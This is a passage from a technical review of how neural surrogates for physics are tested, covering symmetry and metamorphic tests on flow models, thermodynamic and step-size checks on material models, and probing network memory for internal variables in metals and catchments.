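Gruver and colleagues found that much of the error came from aliasing, in which a grid records a fine pattern as a coarser one. Suppose a layer squares a pattern of 6 waves on a row of 16 cells. The result has 12 waves, too many for 16 cells, so the stored values look like 4 waves. If the input then moves half a cell to the right, the 4-wave pattern moves one and a half cells to the left, which puts it two cells from where it should be, with peaks in place of troughs. If the input moves a whole cell, the pattern ends up four cells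 from the right place. That is exactly one wavelength, so the pattern looks correct, and a tester who shifts inputs only by whole cells will miss the aliasing.

Across 410 image classifiers, convolutional networks were no more equivariant than transformers of the same accuracy, although convolution is designed to be equivariant to shifts. The networks also became less equivariant on images unlike their training data. If surrogates behave the same way, a symmetry test on flows like their training data will overstate how equivariant they are on other flows.

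### Rotations in the hidden layers

*How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) measures what kind of quantity each layer of PET contains. PET is a transformer that predicts energies, forces and stresses for arrangements of atoms. It has no built-in rotational symmetry and learns from randomly rotated examples.

Their method rotates the atoms through all orientations and records how the activations vary. In two dimensions, one activation might vary with the angle φ as

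a(φ) = 3 + 2 cos φ + cos 2φ

The constant part, like an energy, is the same in every orientation. The cos φ part, like a force component, repeats after a full turn, and the cos 2φ part, like a stress component, repeats after half a turn. The mean squares of the three parts are 9, 2 and 0.5, so this activation is 78% energy-like, 17% force-like and 4% stress-like. In three dimensions, Domina and colleagues sort activations by angular order (0, 1, 2 and so on) and by whether they change sign under reflection.

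PET's predictions were nearly equivariant. The median ratio of equivariance error to prediction error was 10% for energies, 31% for directly predicted forces and 26% for stresses. The hidden layers mixed angular orders much more than the outputs did, and the last linear layer filtered out most of the components that did not belong in each output. During training, the force output was at first almost independent of orientation, then suddenly began to rotate with the input, as a force should, after about 20 passes through the data. The stress output acquired its second-order angular component only after about 200 passes.

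The analysis also pointed to quantities that PET might struggle to learn because its hidden layers contained little of the component with the required symmetry. One was a measure of a molecule's handedness, which changes sign when the molecule is mirrored. PET made no progress on it for about 120 training passes, until mirror-odd components appeared in the hidden layers and the error dropped steeply. Another was the part of the electron density with angular order 8, which PET failed to learn in 2,000 passes. The network learned it when Domina and colleagues supplied the input geometry up to order 4 or 8, but not when they stopped at order 2. This is good evidence that the missing components caused the failure.

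The failed network's output shrank towards zero. Its equivariance error shrank too, because Domina and colleagues do not divide the error by the size of the output, and an output of zero is the same in every orientation. A tester should therefore always check the size of the prediction as well.

Hänseroth and Dreßler's rotation check scores potentials from 0 to 1. Networks with built-in symmetry scored above 0.98, while PET and ORB scored close to 0. PET's low score is compatible with Domina and colleagues' result, because this check measures symmetry error against the numerical floor, while Domina and colleagues measure it against the prediction error. Hänseroth and Dreßler recommend training on rotated copies as an easy remedy, but PET's usual training already includes random rotations, so this is unlikely to reduce a network's symmetry error to the numerical floor.

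For many purposes the remaining error is harmless. According to *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026), a crystal relaxed with such a network ends up slightly distorted, and software may need looser thresholds to recognise its symmetry, but the distribution of its vibration frequencies is practically unchanged. Averaging predictions over many rotations reduces the error further but takes more computation.

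### Does training on one orientation help another?

Amarel, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Geometry of Partial Differential Equation Emulators*, ask how a network comes to learn a symmetry, or fails to. Suppose training takes a small step to reduce the loss C on a flow x. If the network treats a rotated copy gx as the same problem, the step should reduce the loss on gx too. To first order, the reduction is proportional to

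influence = ∇C(gx)ᵀ χ⁻¹ ∇C(x)

where ∇C is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and the matrix χ accounts for how strongly each change in the weights alters the output. Amarel and colleagues scale the result so that the influence of x on itself is 1. A value near 0 means that training on x does nothing for gx, and a negative value means that it does harm.

The tested models were a convolutional network (a U-Net) and a vision transformer, which divides the grid into patches. Both predict the next state of a two-dimensional flow, and neither had built-in rotational symmetry or rotated training data. Both learned shift equivariance, with a typical error of about 1% or less.

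On compressible flows, both networks handled all eight rotations and reflections of a square about equally well. On viscous flows governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, they handled half turns and reflections across the diagonals but failed on the two quarter turns and on left–right and top–bottom reflections. The error for these four transformations rose by a factor of nearly 10,000, and only for these four was the influence close to zero. The influence had been similar for all the transformations at the start of training, but the difference appeared quickly.

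Amarel and colleagues attribute the failure to the starting conditions, whose distribution is unchanged only by the transformations the networks learned. That can't be the whole explanation, because the starting conditions also favour certain positions, yet the networks still learned shifts. One likely reason is that both designs reuse the same weights at different positions but not in different orientations.

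A bug in the test could produce the same pattern. If the code assigns the two velocity components to the wrong grid axes, it still applies half turns and diagonal reflections correctly, but the other four transformations reverse the flow. The results on compressible flows make such a bug less likely here. Applying every transformation to the reference solver first would rule it out, since the solver should pass.

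When the influence is near zero, more training on the same orientations is unlikely to reduce the equivariance error, and the network needs rotated examples or a different design. The influence is less useful for predicting the size of the error, since the correlation between the two was only −0.17 on the compressible flows.

### When all the cars face the same way

Building in a symmetry can make a surrogate less accurate. In *Symmetry in the Wild*, Rygiel, Suk and colleagues (2026) compared an unconstrained transformer with a similar one with built-in symmetry under rotations, reflections and shifts. They used four sets of simulated flows, one of air around cars and three of blood. All the cars face the same way, as in a wind tunnel. The table gives the median velocity error in percent, first on the original test data and then on randomly rotated test data.

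| Data | Shared alignment | Unconstrained | Unconstrained, trained on rotated copies | Built-in symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | strong | 1.31 / 147 | 2.38 / 2.35 | 2.19 / 2.19 |
| Coronary arteries | weak | 2.02 / 96.7 | 1.37 / 1.35 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
| Brain aneurysms | none | 25.5 / 26.1 | 13.0 / 13.0 | 10.9 / 10.9 |
| Aortic aneurysms | weak | 57.5 / 109 | 46.1 / 45.3 | 39.0 / 39.0 |

The unconstrained network was the most accurate on the original cars, which all face the same way. Its advantage probably comes from this shared alignment rather than its architecture, because the same network lost the advantage when it trained on rotated copies. With aligned cars, an unconstrained network can learn that low values of one coordinate mean the front bumper, where the air arrives, whereas a network with built-in symmetry has to infer from the shape which end is the front.

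*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proves that an equivariant network cannot learn from the alignment. Rotations preserve lengths, so for any weights

‖f(gx) − gy‖ = ‖g f(x) − gy‖ = ‖f(x) − y‖

where y is the correct answer for x. The loss and its gradient are the same whichever way each car faces, so training on aligned cars gives the same network as training on rotated ones.

For blood vessels, whose orientation carries little information about the flow, built-in symmetry reduced the error on all three datasets. It also helped in Huang and Greenberg's square basin, where symmetries improved accuracy more than mass conservation did.

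Testing only on cars aligned like those in the training set is also misleading. The unconstrained network has a velocity error of only 1.31% on the usual test set, but random rotations of up to 5° raise it to 10.5%. Testing with moderate rotations can mislead as well. After training with rotations of up to 15°, the network had a pressure error of 5.6% for test rotations in that range. For arbitrary rotations, its error was 2,921%, compared with 103% for the network trained without rotations.

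Unaligned data can also hide a failure. On the brain aneurysms, the unconstrained network had almost the same average error before and after rotation, 25.5% and 26.1%. But its predictions for a vessel and for the rotated copy may be wrong in different ways, so the similar averages don't show that it respects the symmetry. The tester has to compare the two predictions case by case, as the equivariance error does.

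McConkey and colleagues found a similar effect in networks that add fine detail to a coarse turbulent flow. Eddies point in many directions in the middle of a channel but favour some directions near the wall. Without rotated copies in the training data, the network trained on mid-channel data had an equivariance error of 0.0034 of the average flow speed, compared with 0.017 for the one trained on near-wall data. McConkey and colleagues warn that tests on flows without a preferred direction make new methods look better than they are.

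They also report that networks with lower equivariance errors do better on new flows. Most of this trend comes from differences between the training sets. For a fixed training set, building in the symmetry reduced the equivariance error more than 200-fold but reduced the prediction error on new flows by at most 14%. For the network trained near the wall, the error at a higher Reynolds number (a measure of how turbulent a flow is) stayed at 0.013.

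A fair rotation test must rotate the whole problem, including the boundary conditions. If the tester turns the car but not the wind, the car is now in a crosswind and the correct answer changes. Rygiel and colleagues note that this is a particular risk when the wind is not an input and the network must infer it from the car. A failed rotation test may not matter to a user whose cars always face the same way, but it shows that the network depends on the dataset's convention for orienting cars.

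### Metamorphic testing

Symmetry checks are one case of metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering for programs whose correct output is unknown or takes a lot of computation to obtain. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) calls the original run the source test case and the changed run the follow-up test case. A metamorphic relation is a property that must hold between the inputs and outputs of the two runs.

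Many such relations concern the size of inputs and outputs rather than symmetry in space. In a linear heat problem, doubling all initial and boundary temperatures doubles all later temperatures. If an engineer doubles both the speed and the viscosity of an incompressible flow, the same pattern develops twice as fast. Some relations give only the direction of a change. For example, a heavier load should not make a beam bend less. Hydrologists have tested catchment models in this way.

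The hard part is making sure that a relation really applies. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, accept a relation only if it meets four conditions:

- It follows from the physics or from the way the software represents the problem.
- The test case meets the requirements of the transformation.
- The boundary conditions and outputs still correspond after the transformation.
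- The tolerance is larger than the numerical floor of the measurement.

They applied these conditions mainly to the mesh-based graph network of Pfaff and colleagues, trained on water flowing around a cylinder. Renumbering the mesh points met all four conditions, and the network passed this test exactly. A graph network gives the same answer for any numbering by design, so the test checked the software rather than the physics.

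The mirror test was less straightforward because the cylinder sits 7.2 mm off centre and the mesh is not symmetric. A reflected mesh point can therefore land about one edge length from the nearest real one. Li and colleagues estimated how much error this mismatch causes and used that estimate as the floor. The network's relative violation was 0.74, about four times the floor, but the mismatch might still have caused much of it.

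To find out, they built a perfectly symmetric channel without a cylinder. The violation was 1.10, compared with about 1.41 for two unrelated outputs of equal size. The network therefore lacks exact mirror symmetry, even though its typical one-step prediction error on ordinary test data was only 2.2%. Since its training data included no channels without a cylinder, the 1.10 is a poor guide to the size of the violation in normal use.

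Li and colleagues could not test mass conservation in absolute terms, because their formula for the divergence has an error roughly proportional to the cell size, and on this coarse mesh even the reference flow had noticeable divergence. They instead compared the divergence of the prediction with that of the reference, and the two differed by less than 1%. The threshold for failure was a 50% increase over the reference, so a pass rules out only a large deterioration.

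The same conditions gave different results for air flowing over a wing at close to the speed of sound. Li and colleagues rejected the zero-divergence test because the density varied by a factor of about 2.25 across the field, so zero divergence is not a law of this flow. They also rejected the mirror test because the wing meets the air at an angle.

### Faults that the relations missed

Li and colleagues then inserted ten faults into the software around the trained network and checked whether the renumbering, mirror and divergence tests detected them. They repeated the experiment on six versions of the network.

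| Inserted fault | Detected by |
|---|---|
| Inflow set to zero | divergence |
| Nonzero velocity at the walls | divergence |
| Output not converted back to physical units | divergence |
| Velocity components swapped | mirror |
| Mesh connections scrambled | mirror, in four of six networks |
| Some mesh connections removed | none |
| Output doubled | none |
| Sign reversed in the time stepping | none |
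| Time step doubled | none |
| Sideways velocity set to zero everywhere | none |

Removing connections changed the mirror violation by 32%, below the 50% threshold, so the test missed this fault. A lower threshold would have caught it but might also have raised false alarms.

No threshold on the mirror or renumbering test would catch the doubled output. Let h be a fault that alters the output of a correct surrogate f. If h(gy) = g h(y) for every output y, then

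h(f(gx)) = h(g f(x)) = g h(f(x))

and the faulty surrogate passes whenever the correct one does. Doubling has this property for every rotation, reflection and renumbering, so testing more symmetries does not help. The divergence test missed the fault too, probably because the network predicts the change over one short step, and doubling a small change barely affects the divergence of the whole flow. Li and colleagues multiplied the output by factors from 1.1 to 4, and none of the three tests detected any of them.

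For a similar reason, no test detected the fault when Li and colleagues set the sideways velocity to zero at every mesh point. A reflection reverses the sideways velocity, which leaves zero unchanged. When they zeroed it at only some of the points, even 99% of them, the renumbering test detected the fault in all six networks, because they had chosen the points by number.

To find faults like these, the tester needs a relation that the fault breaks, or at least one known answer. Tests of the heat and viscosity relations above would also miss a doubled output, because they only compare the surrogate's predictions with each other. Comparing one prediction with a solver run would reveal the error.

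## Testing material models: dissipation, time steps and internal variables

A constitutive model turns a history of strain into a history of stress, so a tester can change the strain history and check how the stress responds. A bent metal part, for example, must not release more energy than was put into it. For many metals, pausing the deformation or recording it at shorter intervals should not change the stress. These checks need only strains and stresses. It is harder to check whether a network's memory holds the internal variables of textbook models, such as the plastic strain εᵖ.

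### Work done on a virgin material

The work done on a material per unit volume is W = ∫σ dε. Some of it becomes stored energy ψ, as in a stretched spring, and the rest becomes heat at a rate Φ, the dissipation. At constant temperature, the second law of thermodynamics requires that Φ is never negative:

σ·dε/dt = dψ/dt + Φ,  Φ ≥ 0

Integrating from the start of the test gives

W(t) = ψ(t) − ψ(0) + ∫Φ dt

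A virgin material has no stored energy, so ψ(0) = 0. If ψ is never negative, the right-hand side isn't either, so W(t) ≥ 0 at every moment.

Take a bar with stiffness E = 3 that yields at a stress of 0.6 and does not harden. (The units are arbitrary.)

| Stage | Strain | Stress | Work so far | Stored energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Release | 0.3 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
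| Push back to original length | 0 | −0.6 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

On release, the bar returns the 0.06 it had stored. A surrogate that returned 0.20 would create 0.14 of energy, yet it would pass the test because W would still be positive, at 0.04. The test is therefore most sensitive near the start and loses sensitivity as the material dissipates energy.

A tester who knows the stored energy ψ can check that W − ψ never decreases, which is a much stricter test. In this example ψ = σ²/2E, and the faulty surrogate's W − ψ would fall from 0.18 to 0.04. For other materials, hardening and damage also contribute to ψ, and the tester cannot calculate their contributions from strains and stresses alone. In that case, the tester can repeat a strain cycle until the stress repeats as well. If the stored energy is the same at both ends of the cycle, the work per cycle equals the dissipation and must not be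 negative.

The numerical floor depends on how the tester computes the integral. Suppose a perfect spring of stiffness E stretches to a strain ε and returns, in k equal steps each way. Multiplying each strain step by the stress at its start gives a total work of −Eε²/k, so the spring seems to create energy. Using the stress at the end of each step gives +Eε²/k, which could hide a real violation. Using the average of the two stresses gives the correct answer, zero.

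The starting state also matters, because a part with residual stress from manufacturing already stores energy and can do work on its surroundings without breaking any physical law.

Arora and colleagues applied this reasoning to surrogates for three simulated materials: a one-dimensional metal, a one-dimensional material with plasticity and damage, and a metal under two-dimensional loading. They first added a penalty for negative W to the training loss, but this made no significant difference. A likely reason is that the penalty and its gradient are zero whenever W is positive, and W is usually well above zero after the first few steps.

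They then measured the accumulated difference between the predicted and the reference work, ∫|W_pred − W_ref| dt, and described it as a departure from thermodynamic consistency, but it measures accuracy. A surrogate whose work is always 10% too high has a large difference but may still obey the second law, while a tiny error near the start can make W negative. The differences rank the surrogates by how well they track the work and do not show how often any of them violated the second law.

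### Building the second law in

Thermodynamics-based networks obey the second law by design. Instead of predicting stress directly, they learn the stored energy and derive the stress from it. In the version by Raj and colleagues, one network gives the energy ψ(ε, ξ), where ξ stands for the internal variables. Another gives a dissipation potential D, whose slope is the resistance to changes in ξ. In simplified notation,

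σ = ∂ψ/∂ε,  ∂D/∂ξ̇ = −∂ψ/∂ξ

where ξ̇ is the rate of change of ξ. By the chain rule,

σ·ε̇ = dψ/dt − (∂ψ/∂ξ)·ξ̇ = dψ/dt + (∂D/∂ξ̇)·ξ̇

The last term is the dissipation Φ. If D is convex with its minimum at ξ̇ = 0, it never decreases as ξ̇ moves away from zero, so Φ can't be negative.

Raj and colleagues build in only part of this condition. Their network uses an equivalent potential D*, a function of the driving force p = −∂ψ/∂ξ whose slope is the rate ξ̇. The architecture guarantees that D* is bowl-shaped, but only a penalty in the training loss pushes its minimum toward p = 0. If training leaves the minimum at p = 0.01, with D* = ½(p − 0.01)², the dissipation is p(p − 0.01), which is negative for driving forces between 0 and 0.01. The violation is at most 0.000025, so it would rarely matter in practice, but the network can in principle fail a second-law test.

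Raj and colleagues also checked what happens under extreme compression, far outside the training data. Without an extra term in the energy, the predicted stress stayed finite as the volume went to zero, so a finite pressure could crush the material to a point. The term they added is almost constant within the range of the data and grows steeply outside it, which makes the pressure rise without limit as the volume goes to zero.

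Arora and colleagues object that thermodynamics-based networks bring back the assumptions that learning from data was meant to avoid, such as a particular form of the energy or family of internal variables. But these assumptions also narrow down what the hidden variables can be, which makes those variables easier to compare with physical ones.

### Pauses and smaller steps

In a rate-independent material, stress depends on the sequence of strains but not on how fast the material goes through them. Many metals come close to this at room temperature. The stress in a rate-independent material therefore stays constant while the strain does, a property called stationarity. Recording the same strain path in finer steps also gives the same stress, which is called self-consistency. According to Arora and colleagues, Bonatti and Mohr documented that standard recurrent networks lack self-consistency.

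A recurrent network updates its memory with every input, even if the strain has not changed. In the LSTM rule c(t+1) = g·c(t) + i(t+1), if g = 0.99 and i = 0 at some strain, the memory c shrinks to 37% of its value after 100 identical inputs. The predicted stress may then have changed even though the strain has not. To test stationarity, the tester repeats the same strain input and checks whether the predicted stress changes. In a viscoelastic material, the stress should relax while the strain is held constant, so the tester instead compares the prediction with the known relaxation curve.

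To test self-consistency, Arora and colleagues trained surrogates on 50-step paths and then ran them on 100 zig-zag paths, sampled at 50 and at 1,000 steps. The feedforward networks predict the next stress from the last few strains and stresses, then use their own predictions as inputs. The recurrent network is a GRU, a gated design similar to the LSTM. The Fourier operators read the whole strain path at once. The table gives the average error for the one-dimensional metal.

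| Surrogate | Error with 50 steps | Error with 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, last step only | 1.51% | 13.27% |
| Feedforward, last 10 steps | 1.20% | 9.87% |
| Recurrent (GRU) | 0.32% | 12.41% |
| Fourier operator | 4.28% | 7.49% |
| Fourier operator with attention | 0.75% | 2.01% |

The recurrent network was the most accurate at the training step size, but its error grew almost fortyfold with finer steps. Its predictions for the same physical path at the two step sizes must therefore differ by about 12% of the stress. A finite-element program sets its own time steps, so a tester who used only 50-step paths would have picked the wrong surrogate.

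Arora and colleagues say the error of the operator with attention was essentially the same at both resolutions, but it nearly tripled, so the invariance is approximate. Some of the increase may come from the test itself, because sampling a zig-zag path at 50 points cuts off some of its corners and slightly changes the loading. Running the reference model at both step sizes would show how large this effect is.

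Their test also refines every part of a path equally. A rate-independent material should give the same stress even if the path runs quickly at first and slowly later. But a Fourier layer splits the path into waves in time, and a change of speed changes those waves, so an operator could pass the refinement test and still predict a different stress when the speed varies along the path.

An operator that reads the whole strain path might also let future strain affect the stress it predicts. In Arora and colleagues' design, the attention step excludes later times, but the Fourier step that follows it mixes all times. A direct test would change the strain after some moment and check that earlier stresses stay the same. Arora and colleagues ran a similar test, cutting one path off at ten different times and predicting the stress for each shortened path. The error stayed between 0.33% and 1.06%,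 so the missing future made little difference on that path.

### Update rules that respect pauses

Some designs make the memory update proportional to the size of the step. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Gaussian Process State Space Formulation for Materials Constitutive Modeling*, use the rule

z(t) = z(t−1) + r·|Δκ|

where z is the memory, r is a rate predicted by a small neural network, and κ is the equivalent strain, a single number for how distorted the material is. During a pause Δκ = 0, so the memory and the stress stay exactly constant.

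With smaller steps, the rule approaches the differential equation dz/dκ = r for increasing κ. Suppose that r = 1 − z, z starts at 0 and κ rises from 0 to 1. A single step gives z = 1, ten steps give 0.651 and a hundred give 0.634, while the exact answer is 0.632. The result still depends on the step size, but it converges as the steps shrink, which the form of an ordinary recurrent update does not guarantee.

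This guarantee depends on the choice of κ. The equivalent strain measures the size of the distortion but not its direction. If a metal goes gradually from stretching to shearing at constant κ, it keeps deforming plastically, but the memory in this rule doesn't change. Xu and colleagues developed their version for concrete-like materials under compression, and they note that other materials may need a different κ.

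For rate-dependent materials, the update can use time instead of strain. Liu, Ocegueda and colleagues (2023), in *Learning macroscopic internal variables and history dependence from microscopic models*, call their version a recurrent neural operator. It consists of two networks, f and g:

σ(t) = f(ε(t), ξ(t)),  dξ/dt = g(ε(t), ξ(t))

In each step, the program multiplies g by the time step and adds the result to ξ. A user can therefore train the operator with one step size and run it with another, and the memory can still relax during a pause. The form resembles a textbook material model, with f as the stress–strain relation and g as the evolution law for the internal variables, except that training determines what those variables are.

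### Principal components of the memory

Koeppe and colleagues looked for textbook internal variables in the memory of recurrent networks, using three one-dimensional materials with known equations. One is a rubber-like elastic material whose stress depends only on the current stretch, so it has no internal variable to find. The other two each have a history variable.

The dataset contained 10,000 generated loading histories per material, each with 10,000 steps, and 70% of the histories were used for training. An automatic search chose the architectures. The principal components of the network's memory over time were then computed for one random test history from each of the two materials with memory.

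| Material | Network | Known history variable | First principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal (plastic) | one LSTM layer, 52 units | plastic strain | follows the plastic strain with opposite sign |
| Viscoelastic solid | three GRU layers, 120 units each | stress in the viscous branch | differs from it and resembles a modified exponential |

In both cases the second and third components were negligible. Koeppe and colleagues concluded that the first network had identified the plastic strain and that the second had found something like the closed-form solution for viscoelasticity. They also concluded that the networks were not giving right answers for wrong reasons, but the experiment lacks the controls to support this.

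The main problem is that the history variables were among the training targets. The first network had to output both stress and plastic strain, and the second both strain and branch stress. Because the last layer is linear, training forced a weighted sum of the activations just before it to reproduce the history variable, so finding a similar signal in the memory is not very surprising.

Koeppe and colleagues also judged the match by eye and did not compare it with a null network. The state of an untrained recurrent network already contains a smoothed version of its input, and in this metal the input, strain, is similar to the plastic strain. With E = 1 and a yield stress of 0.6, the two never differ by more than 0.6, whereas the random strains that define the loading histories have a standard deviation of 1. A component that merely followed the strain with some delay could therefore look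 like the plastic strain in a plot.

A small principal component can still affect the output, because the last layer can amplify it. Stress and plastic strain are not multiples of each other, so a purely linear readout can't produce both from a single component. To produce both, the network must also use the smaller components or the gates and nonlinear functions between memory and output.

The exponential in the viscoelastic network is weak evidence as well. When the stress is constant, the branch stress in this material also decays exponentially, with a time constant of 0.25. The memory of a gated network often settles in a similar way under constant input, even without training. An exponential shape therefore doesn't distinguish between the closed-form solution, the history variable and an untrained network.

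Later work has only partly filled these gaps. Pati and Mallikarjunaiah (2025), in *Neural Networks as Physics-Consistent Surrogates*, studied more complicated materials and found that the principal components of an LSTM trace closed loops under cyclic loading. They take this as evidence that the network stores the plastic history, but any memory that lags behind a cyclic input can trace a loop. They also found that the previous plastic strain influenced the prediction more than the current strain did. However, their analysis treats the previous plastic strain as an input feature, so the network apparently received the variable it was supposed to learn.

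Guevara Garban, Chemisky and colleagues (2027), in *Non-Linear Mechanical Field Reconstruction*, train an LSTM to predict only the average stress in a metal plate with a hole from its average strain. They do not train it on the internal variables, but they report that its hidden states suggest a low-dimensional structure related to those variables.

### When strain and stress already give the answer

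Even without plastic strain as a training target, finding it in a network for Koeppe and colleagues' metal would mean little. In that material

εᵖ = ε − σ/E

so anyone who knows the current strain and stress can calculate the plastic strain. A network that receives the strain and predicts the stress accurately has both. It need not use plastic strain at all, because the next stress is simply the old stress plus E·Δε, cut off at ±0.6. A network could store the last strain and stress, apply this rule and still pass a linear probe for plastic strain. The branch stress in the viscoelastic solid has the same weakness, since it equals σ − E·ε.

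A more informative target is a variable that the current strain and stress do not determine. One example is accumulated plastic strain, the total plastic deformation in both directions, which textbook models use to describe how many metals harden as they deform. Two paper clips can have the same strain, stress and plastic strain even though one has been bent back and forth more often. That clip has a higher yield stress, so it will respond differently to the next bend.

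The stress in the data must also depend noticeably on this variable. Arora and colleagues' one-dimensional metal hardens, but a feedforward network that received only the last strain, the last stress and the new strain had an error of just 1.51% at the training step size. A likely reason is that hardening in this material is 95% complete once the accumulated plastic strain reaches 0.3, while the test paths swing between strains as large as −1 and 1. After the first large swing, the yield stress is nearly constant, so the network can predict the new stress without information about how much the metal has hardened.

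### Different memories, identical stress

A viscoelastic solid with one viscous branch shows why a network that predicts stress perfectly may not contain the textbook variable in recognisable form. The model has a spring of stiffness E next to a branch in which a second spring, of stiffness E₁, pulls on a damper. If v is the stretch of the damper, then

σ = E·ε + E₁·(ε − v),  dv/dt = (ε − v)/τ

With E = 1, E₁ = 0.5 and τ = 1, if the strain jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, then v = 0.632 and σ = 1.184 after one unit of time.

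Like the paper-clip model that stores 3εᵖ, a network can store h = 3v instead and use

σ = E·ε + E₁·(ε − h/3),  dh/dt = (3ε − h)/τ

This gives the same stress. The memory can also be a curved function of v. With h = eᵛ, the equations become

σ = E·ε + E₁·(ε − ln h),  dh/dt = h·(ε − ln h)/τ

After one unit of time, h has risen from 1 to 1.882, but a model that uses h = eᵛ gives the same stress as one that uses v, at every moment and for every strain history. A neural network can approximate the logarithm that recovers v from h, so the stress data give no reason to prefer v to eᵛ.

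For the network that stores eᵛ, a linear probe's score for v depends on the range of the test data, even though eᵛ determines v exactly. If v is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe recovers it with R² = 0.98. If v ranges from −3 to 3, R² drops to 0.67.

Liu and colleagues show that any smooth, invertible change of the internal variables in their recurrent neural operator gives an equivalent operator, once f and g change to match. Two training runs on the same data can therefore produce different internal variables. Xu and colleagues say the same of their model and warn against giving individual memory coordinates a physical meaning without further evidence.

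Textbook models also allow some choice of internal variable. One textbook may describe the viscous branch by the damper's stretch v, and another by the branch stress, E₁·(ε − v). The branch stress depends on the current strain ε as well as on v, so no function of v alone can reproduce it. A network that stored v would fail a comparison with the branch stress unless the probe also received the strain.

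However, a smooth invertible change of the internal variables can't alter their number. Liu and colleagues find this number by training operators with more and more variables until the test error stops falling, which they say happens sharply. For layered composites, they needed fewer variables than theory suggested. Raj and colleagues settled on six for magnesium. The count depends on the loading paths in the data and the accuracy the tester requires, but not on how a particular network encodes its memory.

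### When only a linear change remains

Raj and colleagues proved that the freedom is much smaller for thermodynamics-based networks of the kind described above. If two such networks give the same stress for every strain history, and a smooth invertible map T turns the internal variables of one into those of the other, then T must be linear.

The case of one variable shows why. Let the dissipation potentials be ½a·ξ̇² in one network and ½b·η̇² in the other, with η = T(ξ). By the chain rule η̇ = T′(ξ)·ξ̇, and since both networks must dissipate energy at the same rate,

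a·ξ̇² = b·T′(ξ)²·ξ̇²

The slope T′ is therefore constant, either √(a/b) or −√(a/b), so T is a straight line. It passes through the origin because both variables start at zero.

This rules out the network that stores eᵛ. In the viscoelastic solid, the dissipation potential is ½E₁τ·v̇². With h = 3v, it becomes ½(E₁τ/9)·ḣ², which still depends only on the rate ḣ. With h = eᵛ, it becomes ½E₁τ·(ḣ/h)², which also depends on h itself, so the design doesn't allow it.

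The proof for several variables follows the same main steps. Equal stresses imply that the two stored energies can differ only by a function of ξ, and by the evolution laws, that function must be constant. The two dissipation potentials must therefore agree after a change of variables given by the slope of T. In suitable coordinates, that slope could vary from place to place only by rotations. The slope of a smooth map can't be a different rotation at different places, so the slope of T is constant.

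The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The dissipation potential is smooth and strictly bowl-shaped, has its minimum at zero and depends only on the rates of the internal variables.
- Strain histories exist that bring the internal variables to any combination of values and rates within some region.
- Both networks have the same number of internal variables, and a smooth invertible map connects the two sets.
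- The stresses agree for all strain histories, including those outside the data.

Rate-independent plasticity does not meet the first assumption, because its dissipation potential has a kink at zero and straight sides. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Koeppe and colleagues' metal or any of Arora and colleagues' three materials, although its conclusion might still hold for some of them. The second assumption can fail when there are more internal variables than strain components. In a one-dimensional bar with two viscous branches, for example, a single strain can't control both branches independently.

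Raj and colleagues tested the prediction on simulated magnesium with 128 randomly oriented grains. They trained two networks from different random starting weights, each with six internal variables. The two sets of variables looked different, but a linear map fitted to the training histories converted one into the other with a median error of about 3% on both training and test histories. This is close to the error of about 2% in the predicted stress, so the result agrees well with the theorem.

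Still, the example with eᵛ shows that a curved relation can look almost straight over a small range. Repeating the comparison with two networks that lack the energy structure would show whether that structure is responsible for the linear relation. The agreement also doesn't show what the six variables mean physically. Raj and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether the averaged response of this material has a true energy and dissipation potential, so there are no true internal variables to compare the six with.

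### Comparisons that remain meaningful

A linear probe is the right tool for a network that the theorem covers, as long as the probe uses all the internal variables together. For a general recurrent network, a failed linear probe is not evidence that the variable is missing. The probe has to allow nonlinear relations and should also receive the current strain. Even then, success is informative only if strain and stress don't already determine the variable. The same limits apply to probing the memory cells of catchment models.

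A tester can also use only a network's outputs to check whether it tracks an internal variable. For accumulated plastic strain, the tester prepares two strain histories that end at the same strain and stress in the reference model but include different amounts of cyclic loading. Both then continue with the same further strain. The reference stresses differ because one sample has hardened more, and the surrogate's stresses should differ by the same amount. This test works for any architecture, but it checks only the variable's effect on stress, not how the network stores it.

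A tester can check the network's memory by comparing relaxation times. The tester holds the input constant until the memory settles, changes the memory slightly and measures what fraction of the change remains after one time step. For a single variable v with relaxation time τ and a time step Δt, the fraction is e^(−Δt/τ). It is the same whether the network stores v, 3v or eᵛ, because a smooth change of variables is approximately linear for small changes. If the network has many memory units, the tester compares the change that fades most slowly.

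For Koeppe and colleagues' viscoelastic solid under constant stress, the relaxation time is 0.25 and the time step is 0.0001, so a fraction of 0.9996 should remain after each step. In a metal below its yield stress, the plastic strain doesn't fade, so the fraction should be exactly 1.

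## Testing rainfall–runoff networks: water stores and the response to warming

A catchment, the land that drains to one point on a river, has internal variables, as a metal does. Rain may reach the river within hours or stay in the soil for weeks, and snow may lie until spring, so the river's flow depends on how much water the catchment already holds. Traditional process models track the water in the snowpack and in several layers of soil. A rainfall–runoff network instead learns from records. Typically, an LSTM takes in a year of daily weather and predicts the river's flow on the last day. Neither snowpack nor soil moisture is used as an input or a training target.

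A tester can look for these stores in the network's memory, or change the weather inputs and check how the predicted flow responds. Both tests are harder here than for a simulated metal, because the training data are measurements and nobody knows exactly how much water a real catchment holds.

### Memory cells that follow snow and soil water

Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, trained a small LSTM with ten memory cells on each of two American catchments, one where 56% of the precipitation falls as snow and one with no snow. They correlated each memory cell with the snowpack, the upper soil water and the lower soil water over the input year. In both catchments several cells had correlations above 0.5 with the soil stores, and in the snowy one some cells also followed the snowpack. The dataset contained no measurements of these stores, so they took values from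 a process model of the same catchments, a choice they call "far from optimal".

A correlation of 0.5 is weak evidence when both series follow the seasons. Two yearly sine waves have a correlation of cos φ, where φ is the difference in their timing expressed as an angle, so waves two months apart still reach 0.5. Correlations below −0.5 also count as matches here, so a yearly wave with random timing would match two times out of three. A memory that only followed the seasons would therefore produce many matches.

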